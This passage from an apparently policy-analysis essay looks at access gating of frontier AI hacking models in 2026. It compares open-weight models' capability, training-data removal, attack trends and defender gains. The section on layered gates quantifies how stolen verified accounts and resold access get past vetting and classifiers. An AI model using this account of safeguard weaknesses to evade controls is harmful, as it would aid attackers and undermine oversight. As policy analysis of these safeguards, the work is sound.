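Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate, but the true lead could be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks of general ability, puts the lead at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose answers models can't have memorized. If the lead in hacking is also longer on private tests, estimates based on public ones such as ExploitBench are too short.

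The lead also depends on the kind of work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the best closed models keep a clear advantage in long operations, where a model has to recover from setbacks and stick to a plan. Both models that AISI reported as solving Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, are closed.

An average can also hide sudden jumps. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests when it appeared. AISI warned in the summer that its estimate didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. GLM-5.3 repeated it on ExploitBench about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at the short end of the range.

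Price may matter to attackers as much as ability. AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### What open-weight developers hold back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor or ban users or withdraw the model, so it has to act before the release. Two Chinese companies did so in 2026.

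Moonshot removed hacking material from the data and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The removal doubled the model's distance from a perfect score. But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so general progress raised the score several times more than the removal lowered it. This is plausible because much of hacking is understanding code, and Moonshot kept the model's coding skills.

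Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and a model can meet that standard while still helping many criminals. Removing the material also weakens the model as much for the hospital's tester as for an attacker, although neither has to apply for access. Someone with enough data and computing power could train the missing skills back in.

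Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and held the weights back for two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require for their strongest hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but not to install the fixes on most of the world's computers.

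### Attacks in autumn 2026

On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. The centre said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

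Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was more than seven times the spring rate. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

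These reports are good evidence that attacks increased, but they can't show by themselves whether gating works. Even if every gate worked perfectly, attackers would switch to open-weight models, and attacks would rise as those models improved, just as they would rise if every gate failed. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic and OpenAI had sold their strongest models without restrictions.

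The British centre describes attackers getting AI from two sources, resold access and open models. Those who use resold access have got past a gate, while those who use open models may have chosen them because they couldn't get past one. The centre also found that the attacks weren't new in kind. This may be because gates are keeping the most advanced abilities from criminals, or because criminals don't need those abilities while so many systems lack basic protection.

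The Japanese figure also includes breaches that didn't involve AI, because it counts all reported breaches by unauthorized access. A break-in at one shared supplier can raise the count by leading many of its customers to file reports.

To test whether gating works, investigators would need to record which model each attacker used, whether the attacker had first tried a gated one, and whether the attack needed abilities that open-weight models lack. A rise in resold access to models such as Mythos 5.2 would be evidence that gates were failing, but simple attacks with open-weight models could increase whether or not the gates worked.

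### What defenders gained

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published the clearest figures on what a defender can do with restricted access. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

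The new model explains only part of the improvement. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement mainly to more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering out false findings. Claude Opus 4.6 had already found 22 Firefox flaws in February, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic notes that those 14 equal almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

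Kumari reports that users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software across Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in publicly disclosed flaws after Mythos appeared, another sign that AI is finding them at scale. But finding a flaw is only the first step in protecting users. In a hypothetical example, defenders report 1,000 flaws, and maintainers confirm 900 and fix 600 before attackers get a similar model. If 80 percent of the affected computers install each fix, the average computer is safe from 480 of the 900 confirmed flaws, or 53 percent.

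A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was and they can exploit it against anyone who hasn't updated. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the period before users install a published fix the patch gap. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who find flaws faster therefore also have to deliver updates faster, or some of the benefit will go to attackers with open-weight models.

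These gains came from giving defenders a strong model, which they would also have had if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Gating's contribution was to keep most attackers from using the model to search the same Firefox code while Mozilla was repairing it. How much harm this prevented is unknown.

### What gating cost defenders

A defender who waits for approval loses part of the lead that gating is supposed to provide. The table compares the waiting times in Anthropic's programs with the short and long estimates of the lead:

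| Wait | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Two days, the target for Defense Access | 2% | 1% |
| Two weeks, the target for Red Team Access | 11% | 7% |
| Two months, the time some organizations spent lobbying to join Glasswing | 50% | 29% |
| One year, the minimum age for a small testing firm with no accreditation or published credits | All of it | All of it |

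The first delay hardly matters. The last delay means a new firm will always work with abilities that criminals already have from open-weight models.

Gates can do the most harm when they block a defender during an attack. Hugging Face's staff couldn't use the leading models for parts of their response to the July break-in, so they turned to GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The safeguards restricted only the victim, because the attacking agents ran without them. Even with Daybreak Blue, a hospital that hasn't applied before an attack could face the same problem. Classifiers also interrupt ordinary programming, as they did after Fable 5 returned.

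Some defenders can't get the strongest help. Independent researchers normally can't join the tiers meant for exploit development, and organizations outside the US depend on the US government as well as the developer for access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers who lost Anthropic's models in June had no contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge, though they consider that hedge more vulnerable to political decisions than people assume. In October China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding flaws. If the final rules cover open-weight models, foreign defenders could lose access to future ones, though the copies they already have would keep working.

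How much gating hinders defenders overall is harder to measure than the number of bugs Mozilla fixed. A developer can count refusals, but not the flaws that a refused researcher would have found or the access applications that people never submitted.

### How several gates work together

Several imperfect gates together can let through far fewer attacks than any one of them alone. In a hypothetical example, vetting misses 20 percent of malicious attempts, the classifier misses 10 percent and account investigation misses 50 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of attempts get through all three (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01).

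Someone who steals a verified account bypasses vetting and faces a looser classifier, because the account belongs to an approved tester. If that classifier misses 60 percent of attempts and investigation still misses half of those, 30 percent get through (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

Even a few stolen accounts can therefore cause most of the harm. Suppose 5 percent of malicious attempts use one. Overall, 2.45 percent of attempts get through, and about three fifths of those come from stolen accounts. Better protection of approved accounts then helps more than stricter vetting:

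| Change | Ordinary attempts that get through | Attempts with stolen accounts that get through | All attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30% | 2.45% |
| Vetting misses 10% instead of 20% | 0.5% | 30% | 1.98% |
| Login and device checks stop 80% of thieves | 1% | 6% | 1.25% |

Real gates probably don't fail independently, because a well-prepared attacker is more likely to get past all three. In the worst case, every ordinary attempt that gets past the classifier also gets past the other two gates, so 10 percent of ordinary attempts get through instead of 1 percent. Investigation may also catch an attacker only after the exploit has run. The first two gates would then have to prevent the damage alone, and they miss 2 percent of ordinary attempts and 60 percent of those with stolen accounts.

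Open-weight models change the result even more. In the original example, the gates block about 975 of 1,000 malicious attempts. If an open-weight model is good enough for 40 percent of the blocked attacks, 390 of them go ahead anyway, and the gates prevent 585. Adding the login and device checks would block 12 more attempts but prevent only about seven more attacks. At that point, the ability of open-weight models matters far more than further improvements to the gates.

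### The argument over buying time

The best argument for gating is that a lead of even a few months can let defenders make lasting repairs. Once a Firefox user has installed a fix, that flaw stays closed after attackers get an equally good model. The blogger jyn is alarmed at how cheaply a smaller version of GLM-5.3 can run attacks, but credits Glasswing and Daybreak with doing a lot of good before anyone could download such a model.

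However, the head start mostly helps organizations that can fix flaws and deliver updates quickly. Mozilla has a skilled security team and can send updates directly to its users. A hospital may need months to schedule an update to its patient portal, and its software may come from a supplier that was never admitted to any access program. Newer models will also find flaws that earlier ones missed, so defenders need a new head start with each generation. By AISI's estimates, that head start has become shorter since 2025.

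One argument against gating is that it mainly burdens defenders, because criminals don't obey it. Honest testers submit documents and wait, while criminals download an open-weight model or buy stolen access, the two sources the British centre describes. Most of their attacks exploit ordinary weaknesses and don't require Mythos. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that openness helps defence because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

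The reply to this argument is that the severity of attacks matters, not only their number. Gates may do little to stop common break-ins but still prevent a rare attack that uses a new exploit and spreads through widely used software. Closed models are still well ahead at that kind of work. Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web also quotes, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

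The two arguments are about different abilities, so a developer can act on both. It can stop restricting work that open-weight models already do well, such as finding known kinds of flaws, since the restriction slows defenders and barely hinders attackers. It can keep strict gates on building exploits with its newest models, and loosen them as open-weight models catch up. To do that well, it would have to repeat the comparison with open-weight models every few months, because a rule based on Kimi K3's result of zero in July would have been out of date by the end of August.
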